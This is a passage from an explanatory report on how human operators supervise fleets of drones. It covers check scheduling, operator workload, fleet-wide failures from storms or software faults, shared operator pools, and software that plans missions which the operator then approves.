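| C, near masts | 0.02 | 3 min | 2 min ago | In 1 min | 1 in 3,000 |
| D, near a storm | 0.08 | 10 min | 12 min ago | 2 min overdue | 1 in 750 |

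The operator should check D, then C, A and B. In that order, only D will be late. Starting with the aircraft left unchecked longest would put A first and C last. D would then wait another minute for no benefit, and C would be two minutes overdue.

Now suppose D has a problem that takes five minutes to fix. When the operator finishes, C is four minutes overdue, A is just due, and B is due in a minute. The operator should check C, then B, then A. A will be two minutes late, but problems are so rare over farmland that the delay adds only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of discovering one late.

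The same numbers show whether the workload is sustainable. C needs a one-minute check every three minutes, which takes a third of the operator's time, while A takes a thirtieth. All four aircraft together take about 57 percent. Adding a second aircraft like C, or ten more like A, would raise that to about 90 percent, well above the 70 percent at which performance suffers. A company short of operators would therefore gain more from giving C a fallback that lengthens its recovery window than from improving the estimate of A's problem rate.

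When an aircraft reports a problem, the operator has a limited time to respond, counted from when the problem began, and usually deals with that aircraft first. But if the operator has ten minutes to respond and a silent aircraft is due for a check in one minute, there may be time to check the silent aircraft first.

Nobody can do these calculations while supervising a fleet, so software should do them and display the next aircraft to check. It probably shouldn't invite the operator to improve the whole schedule. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the participants who struggled most had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to relieve them. They spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft.

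### When many aircraft need help at once

Fan-out and the queueing table both assume that problems on different aircraft are independent. Suppose ten aircraft each have 0.02 problems per hour. If the problems are independent, then when one aircraft has a problem, there is only about a 3 percent chance that any of the other nine will have one in the next ten minutes. If all the problems came from storms that hit the whole fleet, each aircraft's log would still show 0.02 problems per hour, but all ten aircraft would need help at once, every 50 hours on average. Because the individual problem rates are the same in both cases, the company has to compare the times of problems across its logs to tell which case applies.

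It can then plan for the worst shared event it considers credible. As with the storm in the discussion of Part 108, the limit is the number of aircraft the operator can help in time. With a recovery window of 12 minutes and 2 minutes of work on each aircraft, that limit is six, compared with 11 in the first fan-out example. With six aircraft and the times used in that example, the operator would be busy about half the time on an ordinary day. If managers filled the idle time with more aircraft, the operator could not help them all in time during the shared event.

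During the OFFSET exercise on 17 November 2021, gusts reached 28 miles per hour and the mobile network that carried commands to the vehicles kept failing. Soon after the team launched the swarm, drones of one older model began falling from the sky, probably because the wind tilted them beyond their configured limits. The commander's display wasn't receiving the vehicles' positions, so the commander couldn't start recalling the rest of that model until about six minutes after launch. Adams and colleagues recorded the longest overload of the exercise earlier in the same shift, while the commander was struggling with the network and most of the vehicles were still on the ground.

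A single cause can therefore disable both the aircraft and the operator's tools. Extra staff at the same ground station would not have helped while the link was down. The aircraft would have had to rely on their fallbacks, so a company should check that all its aircraft can use their fallbacks at once. For example, ten drones returning to one landing pad in a storm could create a new problem.

Software faults are harder to contain because they aren't tied to one location. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, point to the nuclear industry's experience with digital controls, where the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. A drone company could have a separate team write the backup controller, so that the main and backup controllers are less likely to contain the same mistake.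 It could also install each update on a few aircraft first to limit how many could fail together.

### Sharing aircraft among operators

A pool of operators can absorb some of these surges. With the same neglect and interaction times as before, if four operators look after eight aircraft each, an aircraft that needs help waits 65 seconds on average. If any free operator can help any of the 32 aircraft, the average wait falls to 15 seconds, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a queue.

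The benefit disappears if operators don't know the aircraft they are helping. If each interaction takes 30 seconds longer because the operator has to work out what the aircraft is doing, the average wait in the pool rises to 87 seconds and all four are busy 93 percent of the time. Operators would do better to keep their own aircraft and call on a colleague only when a queue forms. Each transfer is also a change of control, with the risks that the Nogales crash exposed.

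How the company divides the aircraft among operators matters as much as how many operators it has. Operators often find it easier to supervise aircraft that are close together. Nehme and Cummings describe someone who mentally sorts vehicles into coastal and inland groups, and two of the pilots who tried FleetScape suggested control groups, such as one for each building. But if a storm hits ten aircraft in one district and a single operator has them all, that operator can save six in 12 minutes. If four operators shared the ten, each would have two or three and could finish within six minutes. A company could group aircraft by place in calm weather and split the group when a storm is forecast, while there is still time for an orderly handover.

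Neither arrangement would let operators save every aircraft if a software fault affected an entire fleet of 40. Four operators could save 24 aircraft in 12 minutes, so the other 16 would depend on their fallbacks.

Experimental evidence on shared fleets is thinner, but Whetten, Goodrich and Guo's *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* compared 16 people working alone with 16 pairs. Participants used six robots to search simulated buildings for bombs, and in a harder version they also used eight more to clear mines outdoors. In both versions, people in pairs each controlled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. In the harder version, they also felt less time pressure and answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander.

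The pairs found only slightly more mines than one person working alone, about 30 compared with 28, partly because the remaining mines were harder to find. The second operator was valuable mainly because the pair had more attention left over for something unexpected, which is the benefit a company pays for when it staffs for rare emergencies. Pairs also found more mines when one person took charge of most of the mine-clearing robots, which suggests dividing work by type when a fleet has several kinds of aircraft.

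In some newer interfaces, software supports the operator. Pradhan, Keeler and colleagues (2024) used a simulated wildfire surveillance mission to study an automated assistant for one operator of several small drones. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system in which the operator types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses" and software plans the mission for up to five drones. The software also predicts how long the mission will take with each number of drones, so the operator can decide how many to send.

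Directing five drones with one sentence saves a lot of interaction time, but if the software misinterprets the sentence, all five go to the wrong place. The operator should see the planned routes on a map before approving them. That check might take 20 seconds, still much less than planning five routes by hand.
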